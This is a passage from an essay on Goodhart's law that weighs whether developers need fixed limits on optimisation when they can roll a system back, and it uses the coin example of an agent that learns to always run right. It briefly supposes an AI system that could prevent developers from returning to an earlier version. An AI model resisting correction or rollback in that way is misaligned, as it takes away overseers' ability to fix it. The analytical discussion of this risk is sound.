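The case for a fixed limit therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. If developers can undo the damage, they don't need to know the breaking point in advance, because they can optimise a little, check a held-out measure and return to an earlier version when it falls. But if a system could prevent them from going back, a measurement that shows the decline would come too late. The case is strong for systems that might be able to do this and weak for a program that sorts job applications. Judging its strength for a particular system requires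 evidence about what that system can do, which the theorems about Goodhart's law don't provide.

A limit on optimisation also does little to protect against changed conditions, and a limit on training can make them more dangerous. In the coin example, stopping training just short of a perfect score could leave an agent that always runs to the right, whereas further training on the same correct reward would have removed that fault. Developers should limit optimisation only when the proxy is flawed, so they first have to find out whether it is.
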